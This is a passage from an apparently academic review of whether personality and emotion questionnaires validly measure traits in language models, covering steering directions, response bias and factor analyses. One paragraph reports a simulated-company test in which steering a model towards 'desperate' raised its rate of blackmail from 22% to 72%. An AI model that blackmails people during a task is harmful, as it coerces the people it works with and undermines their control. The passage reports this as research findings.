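The team then tested whether the directions affect what the model prefers. They wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders, which took 4,032 questions. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They also measured the emotion directions while the model read about each activity. The reading for "blissful" correlated .71 with the Elo scores, and "hostile" correlated −.74.

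These correlations alone do not show that the directions influence the choices, so the team steered the model while it read about half of the activities but not the rest. Adding the "blissful" direction raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. By the usual Elo formula, an activity that the model had chosen half the time against some alternative would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 emotions tested, a direction's original correlation with preference was a good predictor of the effect of adding it (r = .85).

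Steering can change more serious behaviour too. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), which compares these findings with emotions in living things, describes a simulated company in which the model could resort to blackmail. Steering the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and steering it the other way reduced the rate to 0%.

This is good evidence that the directions affect what the model does, but not yet that Claude has an emotional trait, because the readings differed between activities within one model. Similarly, most people find a party a happier prospect than a funeral and would choose it for that reason, but that doesn't show which of them are cheerful people.

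Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the directions reflect whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text. They do not by themselves track how the assistant, or anyone else in the conversation, feels over time, although the model can work this out from earlier tokens. Neuroticism is supposed to be stable across situations, so a momentary activation of the "afraid" direction is a poor candidate for it. A lasting tendency of that direction to activate in many kinds of situations would be a better candidate, and it could differ between models.

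### Directions learned from a questionnaire

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answer the 50-item IPIP Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain every rating. As Logan Roy, the media magnate in *Succession*, the model strongly agreed with "I feel little concern for others". As the gangster Tony Soprano, it disagreed and mentioned loyalty to family and friends.

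They then told the model to answer in the style of each character's explanations, asked it ten general questions, and recorded its activations. Some questions, such as what the primary colours are, have little to do with personality. For each trait, they used linear regression to find the direction in the activations that best predicted the characters' questionnaire scores.

These directions were good probes, clearly separating adjectives for people high in a trait from adjectives for people low in it. They were less useful for steering. When the model had to pick five statements about itself from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones, adding the extraversion direction changed which ones it picked. In open-ended writing the same method had little effect, and additional context in the prompt could easily override it. Steering too strongly made the model write gibberish.

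The extraversion direction is defined as the one that best predicts the model's questionnaire answers when it plays a character, and half of the statements in the steering test came from the same questionnaire. The direction therefore isn't independent evidence that the questionnaire measures extraversion in the model. The direction may represent the extraversion of the character the model is playing, which is what Serapio-García and colleagues varied with their personas.

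Researchers also disagree about how the Big Five directions relate to each other. Frising and Balcells found that they were roughly independent, but *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Bhandari and others in which they depended on each other. If these relationships vary with the model or the method, it is harder to argue that the directions are five distinct attributes.

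### What steering leaves open

A successful steering experiment shows that changing a model's activations along a direction changes its answers. To conclude that a questionnaire is valid, researchers would also have to show that the direction is the construct and that natural differences along it explain scores without steering.

A model trained on human writing needs some representation of fear to continue stories about frightened people. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that the model may attribute the fear to a fictional character, the user or a persona. Steering that representation doesn't settle whose fear it is, because altering any concept the model uses to predict text will alter the text. Similarly, a novelist who thinks harder about fear may write a more frightening page without being afraid.

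The same work proposes looking for a structure that tracks the system's own history and circumstances and that emotion concepts from the training text can't fully explain. For example, researchers might find a state that builds up as a model repeatedly fails at a task and changes how the model approaches its next attempt. They would then have to rule out that the model was just continuing a familiar story about frustration, which could be difficult.

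Steering a model along a direction can change its ratings even when natural variation along that direction explains little of the difference between models. Suppose that adding one unit of a "worried" direction raises a model's rating of "I worry about things" by 0.8 points. Two versions of the model differ by one point in their ordinary ratings, but by only 0.05 units along the direction. The direction then accounts for 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 points of the difference. Something else, perhaps a habit of choosing high numbers, accounts for the other 0.96, so it would be a mistake to read the one-point difference as a difference in worry.

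The scale in this example could still be valid on the causal account. Borsboom treats validity as yes-or-no and uses other concepts, such as reliability and bias, to describe how well a test measures its attribute. This keeps the definition clear, but "valid" then means less than most test users would assume, and they would still need to know how strongly the attribute affects the scores.

To estimate it, researchers could measure the direction in several unsteered versions of a model and check whether it predicts their ratings. They could then set the direction to the same value in every version and see how much the ratings still differ. Sofroniew and colleagues did something like the first step for preferences, but they compared activities rather than models. Comparing unrelated models is harder, because a unit in one network doesn't correspond to a unit in another.

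### Freiesleben's objections

Freiesleben thinks the causal account demands too much. It is at least plausible that human reasoning depends on particular biological and cognitive mechanisms, but he finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. He accepts that interpretability might help in principle, but describes the results so far as fragmentary. They mostly concern narrow things, such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition.

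The emotion directions weaken this objection a little, since "desperate" is more abstract than a bridge and affects more of what the model does, but they don't reveal a mechanism for anything as complex as reasoning. A realist can reply that missing evidence leaves a test's validity unknown and doesn't count against the definition. Borsboom expected the evidence to be hard to get. He calls the claim that a test is valid "probably one of the more serious scientific claims one can make".

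Realists can keep most talk of measuring capabilities in models, though some might conclude that researchers should stop it. Freiesleben considers that conclusion too restrictive, because capability words help people describe, predict and evaluate what models do. Borsboom leaves tests designed only for prediction out of his account, much as Meehl exempted practical predictions from his criticism. Borsboom's example is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, whose developers wanted to predict psychiatric diagnoses. A realist would ask a company for evidence of an attribute only if the company claimed that a model does well on a benchmark because it is a good reasoner.

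Freiesleben's last objection is to a weaker realism that identifies a capability with the corresponding behaviour. He argues that a model's behaviour on theory-of-mind tasks may correlate with its behaviour on reasoning tasks but doesn't cause it. Without causes, the realist can only say which behaviours correlate, and the theory becomes much like a network of constructs.

This argument works against anyone who thinks a disposition is only a summary of behaviour. But two behaviours can have a common cause even if neither causes the other, just as one discharge produces both thunder and lightning. In a model, the common cause would be a change that training made to the network. A realist who says this has to look for that change, and so needs the evidence that Freiesleben says is missing.

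Realists who study models do have better tools for that search than psychologists who study people. Borsboom had to allow that an attribute may cause scores even when nobody can intervene on it, but researchers can alter a model's activations and then undo the change. Test theorists defined a person's true score by imagining that he was brainwashed between testing sessions so that no session affected the next. With a model, researchers can keep sessions independent by starting a fresh chat each time.

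Researchers could also intervene without finding a direction. They could take two copies of a model, train one to be more cautious in its advice on food, travel and medicine, without any questionnaires in the training material, and then give both the anxiety scale. If the cautious copy scored no higher, that would be evidence that the scale doesn't detect this disposition. If it scored higher, they would still need the reverse-keyed items to rule out a general habit of agreeing.

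## Whether a transformer answers a questionnaire the way people do

Even if the cautious copy did score higher, it might not have noticed its own caution and reported it, which is roughly what psychologists expect people to do. A model could reach the same rating by a quite different response process, and its score would then mean something different from a person's.

### How people answer

The standard account of how people answer survey questions comes from *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), by Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski. As *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) summarises it, respondents understand the question, retrieve relevant information, form a judgement and map it onto the response scale.

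The woman who rated "I worry about things" first had to work out what counts as worrying. She then recalled some occasions, such as lying awake over a bill. She considered how often this happens, compared herself with other women of her age and concluded that she worries more than most. Finally, she had to decide whether this made her a 4 or a 5. The scale's labels matter most at this last step, and respondents answer more consistently when the labels describe concrete behaviour.

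Jon Krosnick, who studies survey methods, pointed out that many respondents don't go to this much trouble. He called this satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for something good enough. A mildly careless respondent hurries through all four steps. A very careless one skips retrieval and judgement and picks an answer that looks reasonable. People satisfice more when a question is hard, when they are less able to answer it and when they don't much care.

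Such shortcuts affect the data. According to survey research that *GYROval* (2026) cites, people who read a list of options tend to favour the first ones, while people who hear it tend to favour the last. Some respondents agree with a statement whatever it claims, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Acquiescence is one form of directional response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or pick one labelled option, whatever the item says.

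The meaning of a score depends on how the person arrived at it. The woman's anxiety affects her rating mainly through what she remembers and how she weighs it. If she skips the remembering and the weighing, her 4 shows only that 4 looked like a reasonable answer.

### From tokens to a rating

Suppose a researcher gives a model the same item and asks for a number from 1 to 5. The network converts each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers. It then updates these lists in successive layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for the last token can come to reflect the item, the scale and the system prompt together. Other components then transform each list separately. After the last layer, the network computes a score *z* for every token it could produce next, and converts the scores into probabilities:

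*p*ᵢ = e^*z*ᵢ / Σⱼ e^*z*ⱼ

If the ratings 1 to 5 have scores of 1.0, 1.7, 2.6, 3.2 and 2.1, and all other tokens have negligible probability, the probability of a 4 is about 45 per cent and that of a 5 about 15 per cent. Suppose the model also has a bias that adds 1.5 to the score of the token "5", whatever the item says. The probability of a 5 rises to 44 per cent and that of a 4 falls to 30 per cent. At temperature zero, the software then outputs 5 instead of 4, although nothing about worry has changed.

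A model that writes out its reasoning first repeats this computation for every token of the reasoning. It might write that it does not lie awake at night but often warns users about risks, so 3 seems fair. The text reads like retrieval followed by judgement and can influence the rating, but the model might have given a 3 without it. Researchers could check by changing "often warns" to "rarely warns" before the model gives its rating. If the rating stays at 3, those words probably did not produce it.

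*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) studied how models choose a letter in multiple-choice questions. It used activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another and checking whether the answer changes. In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model, patching attention had no effect before layer 22, so the search for the responsible attention heads covered only the last ten layers. This would fit a separate late step that attaches a label to an answer, somewhat like a person's fourth step. But the questions came from a benchmark with correct answers, and the model may treat a question about itself differently.

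### Answers that follow the letter

If a model's ratings depend on the order or labels of the options, the fourth step is affecting the score more than it should. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They took the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B" and so on, and rescaled them to add up to 1.

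Normalised entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its answers. It is 0 if one option gets all the probability and 1 if all options are equally likely. Americans split almost evenly when the survey asks their sex, but most answer "No" when it asks whether they gave birth in the past 12 months, so the entropy of people's answers differs greatly between the two questions. For any given model, the entropy was surprisingly similar on both, as if the question had little effect on how it spread its answers.

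The team then shuffled the answers among the letters. If the letters had no influence, a model would choose each letter equally often, but every model deviated substantially from this, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer deviated most. When the team averaged over all the orders, models that had only been pretrained split almost evenly between the answers to every question. Choosing purely by letter would produce this result. For example, a model that gives "A" a probability of 0.8 regardless of content favours "male" in one order and "female" in the other, which averages to 50/50.

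Post-trained models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4, the model most similar to people, was closer to the census on only six of the 25 questions.

The census questions are a harsh test because they ask for facts that a model has no way to retrieve about itself. A model has no sex or health insurance, so an even split is arguably a sensible answer. But the finding also affects opinion polls, where researchers had used the same method to work out whose views a model represents. Models appeared to agree most with the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. A model that answers 50/50 will look more like a group that divides 55/45 than one that divides 80/20, whatever either group believes. In one set of polls, this explained why models seemed close to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, and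 far from widowed people and those over 65.

### Human shortcuts and model shortcuts

Models could have biases and still resemble people, since people have biases too. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested this with 2,578 pairs of questions based on Pew Research polls. In some pairs, the second version had a change known to affect people's answers. For example, a question about whether the country was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now". Other changes reversed the options, added "don't know" or removed the middle option. As a control, the team introduced typos, which don't change people's answers much.

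They drew 50 answers to each question from nine models, all from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generations. No model followed the human pattern for all five biases, and typos significantly changed the answers of every model. Llama 2 models trained with human feedback reacted less than the pretrained versions to the changes that affect people, but more to typos. Where both versions reacted to a typo, the effect was on average 81% larger in the version trained with human feedback.

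On Krosnick's account, people who are unsure are more likely to take shortcuts, and people with confident opinions are indeed less sensitive to how a question is asked. In seven of the nine models, the team found no relation between how uncertain the model was and how much its answers changed. So even when a model's answers look like satisficing, the cause is probably different from the cause in people. However, the team relied on trends from earlier surveys and did not give its modified questions to people.

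Later findings are mixed. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes 2025 work in which rewording World Values Survey questions affected models in ways that mirrored human biases. But Braun, in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), found that models leaned towards "no" in English, the opposite of acquiescence. That study used 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts, so models could still tend to agree with personality items.

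### What newer models do

Older models differed in which answer position they favoured. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Llama models mostly favoured the first of four options, whereas Claude 3 Haiku favoured the third. Some newer models are much more consistent. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), each model judged each item 33 times, 12 of them with the options in reverse order. For 82.7% of model-item pairs, the answer was the same every time. Listing an option first made it only 2.1 percentage points more likely to be chosen, and changing which letter stood for which verdict made no difference.

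GPT-5 mini was the exception. It leaned towards the last option by 23.3 points in yes/no questions, but towards the first by 15.8 points when the researchers asked it to restate its view openly. A correction that works for one question format could therefore increase the bias in another.

Small open models still have large order effects. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found them in every model it tested, including Gemma 12B and Llama 8B, on 134 opinion questions with four options. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved the average answer by about a fifth of the scale's length, towards the options that came last. On a scale from 1 to 5, that would be 0.8 points, enough to turn a moderately anxious profile into an average one. Order effects in people are usually modest by comparison.

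Written reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. In 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues found that it changed little, and *GYROval* notes that neither reasoning nor telling the model about the shuffling removes the bias. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), current reasoning models can still have an extreme preference for "yes" or "no", depending on the model. Reasoning does help models follow the answer format. In the format tests, it reduced Llama 8B's off-target replies from 41 to 10 out of 3,160.

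Researchers can correct for such habits by averaging over all the orders of the options, or by dividing the model's answer probabilities by those it gives to an item without content. Suppose a model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.8 to the item without content and 0.9 to a real item. Dividing gives 0.9/0.8 for "yes" and 0.1/0.2 for "no", which rescales to about 0.69 and 0.31. If the real item had also got 0.8, the corrected answer would be an even split, and the researcher would have learned nothing from the item.

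Researchers can also do the fourth step outside the model. In one method, the model answers in its own words, and a separate program compares the answer with a description of each point on the scale. This matters most for models that have only been pretrained, which often don't return a usable rating. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that such models tended to list several options instead of choosing one. However, the choice of descriptions affects the score, and improving the fourth step does not make up for a missing second step.

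### What could take the place of memory

When a model rates "I worry about things", it has no nights of worrying to recall, but it could draw on what people write about worry, on what it learned in post-training about the assistant's character, or on some knowledge of how it behaves. Only the last would be much like how a person answers from memory. Lin suggests that a computational analog of introspection would be a system's ability to monitor, control and accurately report on its own activations.

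There is early evidence that language models have limited self-knowledge. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour on simple tasks. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. This did not work for more complex tasks. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky economic choices that contained no descriptions of the chooser, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added the activation pattern for a concept to Claude models while they ran and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, the most successful, detected the concept about 20% of the time.

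Betley's result is the closest to the experiment with the cautious copy. The model's self-description changed because its behaviour changed, without any questionnaire in the training material. But the model may not have examined its own disposition to answer. Training on risky choices could push it towards playing a risk-taker, who would both make risky choices and call himself a risk-taker. On the causal account, the rating might still be valid, because the disposition would have caused it. The lack of self-examination would be a problem only for someone who took the answer as testimony.

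Self-reports can also be inaccurate. Lin cites a study in which the confidence models reported on a questionnaire differed from the confidence they showed on difficult questions. A newly trained habit may be easier to report than a disposition that builds up throughout training, and the experiments provide little evidence about such dispositions.

### Wording alone

A model could produce a convincing profile without any self-knowledge, because items with similar meanings call for similar answers. Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon argue in *Critical debates on quantitative psychology and measurement* (2025) that these similarities in meaning also explain much of what psychologists find in people's questionnaires. Larsen, Yan and colleagues call this idea the semantic theory of survey response in *ALIGNS* (2025).

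The evidence comes from software that estimates how close two texts are in meaning. For example, "The lawn is wet" has a similarity of .80 with "It is raining" and .44 with "The sun is shining". When researchers applied it to the items of a popular leadership questionnaire, the similarities predicted around 80 to 90% of the pattern in people's answers, depending on the statistical model. The software had only the English wording, while the Norwegian respondents answered in Norwegian. In another study, a person's first four or five answers were enough to predict the next 40 fairly precisely.

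Arnulf and colleagues conclude that such correlations reflect how people understand the statements, regardless of what they think of the manager they are rating. Someone who rates two related items 6 and 7 and someone who rates them 1 and 2 have opposite opinions of the manager, but both contribute to the same positive correlation.

This is a serious rival explanation for a model's profile, because much of what a model learns in pretraining is which statements go together. The model then needs only a starting level for its answers, and the meaning of the items determines the rest. In Li and colleagues' study of Amazon recommendations, a random first answer set the level, and the model kept its later answers consistent with it. In persona studies, the biography sets the level.

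Semantic similarity explains less of a model's answers when each item is asked in a fresh chat with no persona. The model can't base its answers on earlier ones, so something else must determine how high or low it answers each time. That could be the assistant character, a directional response bias or a real disposition. Wording can explain why a model's answers to items about worry and stress agree, but not why one model answers 2 to both and another answers 4 to both.

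The theory also has difficulties as an account of people. Statements can be similar in meaning but rarely true together. "It is raining" and "It is snowing" have a similarity of .93, but it rarely does both at once. When similar statements do tend to be true together, that may be why the software rates them as similar. People may write about worry and fear together because they feel them together, and the software learns this from their writing. Predicting people's answers well from text would therefore not show that their feelings are unrelated to those answers.

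The work on anxiety and depression by Larsen and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They compared 31 anxiety items and 35 depression items from widely used health questionnaires. The average correlation between the items' representations in a language model was .751 within anxiety, .775 within depression and .679 across the two. "I felt indecisive" belongs to anxiety and "I had trouble making decisions" to depression, but their representations correlated at .870. The two scales may overlap partly because they ask nearly the same questions, or because the two conditions often occur together. The team had also trained the model on which items researchers group together, so these figures reflect more than wording.

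### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that the others don't.

| What produces the rating | Finding that would favour it |
|---|---|
| A habit about labels or positions | The rating changes with the order of the options, or an item without content gets the same rating |
| The wording of the items | Similarity of meaning predicts which answers agree, even after researchers set the starting level at random |
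| The written reasoning | The rating changes when researchers rewrite the reasons |
| Knowledge of its own behaviour | The ratings follow a change in behaviour that training never described, and the model predicts itself better than another model with the same records |

These explanations are not exclusive, and all four could contribute to one rating. Wording and self-knowledge are the hardest to separate, because a consistently cautious model would give similar answers under either explanation. To separate them, researchers could train a model to behave in a way the wording would not suggest, for example to be very careful in advice about food and reckless in advice about money, and then ask it to rate items about caution in both areas. If the wording drives its answers, it should describe itself as about equally careful in both. If it rates itself as careful with food and reckless with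 money, the ratings must depend on something it learned about these two areas, and researchers could then test whether that is self-knowledge or a role.

Exceptions of this kind are informative in people too. In one study of work motivation that Arnulf and colleagues describe, some professions departed from the pattern predicted from the wording, and these departures correlated strongly with the professions' average incomes.

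## Whether trait scores separate models by their traits

If one model rates items about worry and stress 2 and another rates them 4, a personality profile will describe the second model as more neurotic. But that model might just tend to choose higher numbers, whatever the item. Meyer and colleagues found a way to tell these two explanations apart across a group of respondents, and applied it to their 56 models and to large samples of people.

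### One equation for people and models

They used two sets of tests. One was the 300-item Big Five inventory that Johnson shortened, with answers from 20,993 people. The other contained 24 measures of risk appetite that Frey and colleagues had given to 1,507 people. These measures are 21 self-report scales and three behavioural tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries.

For every answer, Meyer and colleagues assume the same equation:

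*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the answer that respondent *i* gives to item *j*, and *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5). The trait level *θ*ᵢ is on the same scale. The sign *k*ⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, so a high trait level raises the answer to "I worry about things" and lowers the answer to "I keep my cool". The term *b*ᵢ is the respondent's directional response bias, which moves every answer in the same direction regardless of keying, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is noise.

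The equation also covers the lotteries, where *k* records which letter marks the riskier option. Someone who likes risk will choose whichever letter marks the riskier option, whereas someone who likes the letter B will choose B either way.

The noise roughly cancels out over many items. Call a respondent's average rating on forward-keyed items *F* and the average on reverse-keyed items, before any flipping, *R*. Then

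*F* = *θ* + *b*

*R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

The trait enters these averages with opposite signs and the bias with the same sign. Subtracting one equation from the other therefore isolates the trait, and adding them isolates the bias:

*θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

*b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

For example, a model might average 4.0 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2, and its bias is 3.8 − 3 = +0.8. The model is close to the middle of the scale on neuroticism and tends strongly to give high ratings.

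A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would score this model 4.0 and call it rather neurotic, but if they used only the reverse-keyed items, they would reverse-score the 3.6 as 2.4 and call it fairly calm.

A trait estimate near the middle can also be misleading. A model that answers 4 to every item gets an estimate of exactly 3, as if it were moderately neurotic, although the content of the items had no effect on its answers. Five of the 56 models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, gave the same answer to every item.

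### What differs between models

To find out what separates respondents from each other, Meyer and colleagues correlated *F* with *R* across each group. If people differ mainly in neuroticism, those with a high *F* will have a low *R*, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in how high they tend to answer, *F* and *R* will rise together. Assuming that trait and bias are independent, the covariance is

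Cov(*F*, *R*) = *σ*ᵦ² − *σ*ₜ²

where *σ*ᵦ² is the variance of the bias across respondents and *σ*ₜ² is the variance of the trait. Its sign shows which variance is larger. Ignoring noise, *F* and *R* each have a variance of *σ*ₜ² + *σ*ᵦ², so the correlation is

*ρ* = (*σ*ᵦ² − *σ*ₜ²) / (*σ*ᵦ² + *σ*ₜ²)

and the share of the variance that comes from bias is (1 + *ρ*)/2.

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. Bias therefore accounts for 9% of the differences between people [(1 − 0.82)/2] and 84% of the differences between models [(1 + 0.68)/2]. Results were similar for the other traits.

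| Trait | Correlation in people | Correlation in 56 models | Without the five models that gave one answer throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 | +.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 | +.57 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 | +.74 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 | +.55 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 | +.59 |

Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the variation between models and 9 to 16% of the variation between people. Without the five constant responders, the range for models would still be about 78 to 87%. The noise remaining in the averages pulls correlations towards zero and these shares towards 50%, so the true difference between models and people is probably slightly larger.

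These are shares of the differences between respondents, so a high bias share doesn't show that the questionnaire can't measure a trait in a model. If the models all had about the same level of neuroticism, bias would dominate even with a good scale. But ranking these models by their scores mostly ranks them by something other than the trait.

Some models were biased towards high ratings and others towards low ones, so training that rewards agreeable answers doesn't explain the bias well. The bias was also stable within each model, especially within one questionnaire, so stable scores are poor evidence of a trait. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) paraphrased the items of an 18-item inventory and found that eight models' average scores barely changed (r = .99). But the paraphrases kept each item's keying, so a habit of giving high ratings would also have produced stable scores.

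### Reliability without a trait

The equation also predicts how bias affects Cronbach's alpha. Suppose models differ only in how high they tend to answer, and this makes raw ratings on any two items correlate at .30. A scale of ten forward-keyed items would then have an alpha of .81, which most researchers would accept.

Now suppose the models' habits stay the same but five of the ten items are reverse-keyed. After the researcher flips the ratings on those five, pairs of items with the same keying still correlate at .30, but pairs with opposite keying correlate at −.30. Of the 45 pairs, 20 have the same keying and 25 have opposite keying, so the average correlation is about −.03 and alpha falls to −.48.

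Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across their 29 measures (the Big Five and the 24 risk measures). In models, measures with a larger share of reverse-keyed items had a lower average correlation between items (r = −.95). On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, that average was .61 and alpha ranged from .85 to .96. On balanced scales the average fell to about zero, and one behavioural task had an alpha of −.52. In people the relation was much weaker (r = −.41), and balanced scales remained consistent.

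This is a problem for short forms like Johnson's, whose four Anxiety items are all forward-keyed. Meyer and colleagues call the share of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions "response orthogonality". Most instruments that researchers have borrowed for models have too little of it.

The result held up in several checks. The correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95 when the team let the models see earlier items, used the probabilities of the ratings instead of a generated answer, or reversed the order of the options. It was about the same in smaller and larger models. Many reverse-keyed items contain a "not", which models handle unreliably, but leaving those items out of the Big Five analysis hardly changed the correlations between forward- and reverse-keyed averages.

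The high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues reported on the same 300 items don't contradict this. The inventory is nearly balanced, so a habit of giving high ratings could not by itself have produced them. The model consistently played personas with different personalities, which would make *θ* vary across personas, though it varies little among models in their default state.

The evidence from behavioural tasks is more limited, because the main analysis included only three. In one of them, the position of the riskier gamble was correlated with whether the gambles involved gains or losses. A respondent who avoids risk with gains but seeks it with losses, as many people do, could therefore appear to prefer one position.

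### Factor analyses of models' answers

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues had found the same bias earlier, in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, and the models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. Their index of this "agree bias", which is twice Meyer and colleagues' *b*, was 0.6 for GPT-4 and up to 1.5 for the other models, but averaged close to zero among about a million people. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of the people.

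They then had each model answer another Big Five inventory, the BFI-2, as 100 different personas and looked for the five factors in the answers. In people's answers, the items group fairly cleanly into five factors, one for each trait. None of the models reproduced this pattern, with or without the earlier answers in the context.

The team also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify beforehand which items belong to which factor and then measure how well that structure reproduces the correlations. On an index where 1 is perfect and .95 is the usual minimum, GPT-4 scored .58 at best. People scored only .71 on the earlier questionnaire, so a poor score alone doesn't distinguish models from people. When researchers added a factor for the tendency to agree, human answers to the BFI-2 reached or came close to acceptable fit, but the analysis of the models' answers did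 not reach a solution. GPT-4's alphas were still .90 or higher.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared 365 people with three GPT models on the HEXACO-60, a test of six personality traits. They ran each model about 400 times at different temperatures and treated each run as a separate respondent. In the human data, the items grouped mostly as the theory predicts. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, whichever trait they measured. A bias toward one end of the rating scale could produce such a factor, because reverse-scoring also flips the bias on those items.

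Peereboom and colleagues also gave the models a scale of "dark" traits, such as psychopathy and sadistic cruelty. In people, these traits had correlations of −.33 to −.57 with honesty-humility. In GPT-3.5 the correlation was about +.41, so runs that scored higher on honesty-humility also tended to score higher on dark traits. GPT-4's correlations were negative, as in people. They warn that a researcher who looked only at these total scores might have accepted the questionnaires for GPT-4, although the items did not group in any sensible way in its answers.

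The missing factors are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because a stable level of extraversion in GPT-4 would be the same in all 400 runs, and factor analysis relies on differences between runs. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that this problem arises if a model is more like one person than a population. Personas add variation, but only in the role the model plays. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) reports that the five factors overlapped more in simulated respondents than in people, and that the Big Five structure could not be recovered. Serapio-García and colleagues considered conventional factor analysis inappropriate for their persona data because they had repeatedly combined the same biographies with different instructions.

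### Bias or a refusal to claim feelings

Comparing many models avoids that problem. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item at a time and at a temperature of 1. They calculated one score per questionnaire for each model and found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in these scores, while the next largest accounted for 12%. Questionnaires on mindfulness and on the need for definite answers thus largely separated the models along the same dimension.

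They think this component partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. Relative to how much they disagreed when told to answer as a typical person, models disagreed most about items on things like mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. Psychology students rated nearly 300 items without seeing the models' answers. The more an item attributed an inner life to the respondent, the more agreement with it tended to go with a high score on the component. Socially desirable content had a stronger relation in the opposite direction. The ratings explained only 22.1% of the differences between items, so much of the component remains unexplained.

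Some of Meyer and colleagues' results may have another explanation. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" are keyed in opposite directions, but both describe someone with feelings. A model trained to deny having feelings might disagree with both, and one that readily talks like a person might agree with both. Both patterns would count as bias in the equation, even though the content of the items would have caused them.

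Plisiecki and colleagues' method can't fully separate the two readings either, because they derived each questionnaire's score from the models' own answers, which a directional bias could also shape. But Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in lottery choices, which don't require claiming a feeling. Both mechanisms may contribute, and researchers could test this by balancing the keying separately for items that mention feelings and items that don't.

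Socially desirable answers cause the opposite problem. A model that favors such answers will agree with items that describe it as calm and kind and disagree with undesirable ones, so the equation counts this bias as part of the trait.

### Differences that survive the correction

Models may still differ in ways other than a tendency to choose high or low numbers. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for such differences by having models rate words instead of answering questionnaires. Ten open models rated over 100,000 words on up to 14 properties, such as how exciting, concrete or moral each word is. They rated each word five times at a temperature of 1, which gave 74.9 million ratings.

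The equation treats each rating as the sum of the overall average, a term for the word, a term for the model, a term for that combination of model and word, and noise. Suppose models on average rate "storm" 7 and "pillow" 2 for excitement. A model that rates them 8 and 3 is one point high on both, which is bias. A model that rates them 6 and 3 has no overall bias, but it rates "storm" as less exciting and "pillow" as more exciting than other models do. If it does so every time, the equation assigns the difference to the term for that model and word, which Kriegmair and Wulff call idiosyncrasy.

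Idiosyncrasy accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how strongly it suggests a gender. Agreement between models accounted for 32.1%. Kriegmair and Wulff label this shared part "Trait", but it is what the models have in common, not a trait of any one model. A model's idiosyncrasies on one property were much easier to predict from its own idiosyncrasies on other properties than from other models' idiosyncrasies.

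These differences are systematic and respond to content, whereas the personality scores mostly did not show such differences. But they may identify a model more than they describe its personality. If a model took "adder" to mean a device that adds numbers instead of a snake, it would rate the word as less frightening and less alive each time, and the misreading would look like individuality. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist in longer contexts or predict what the models do.

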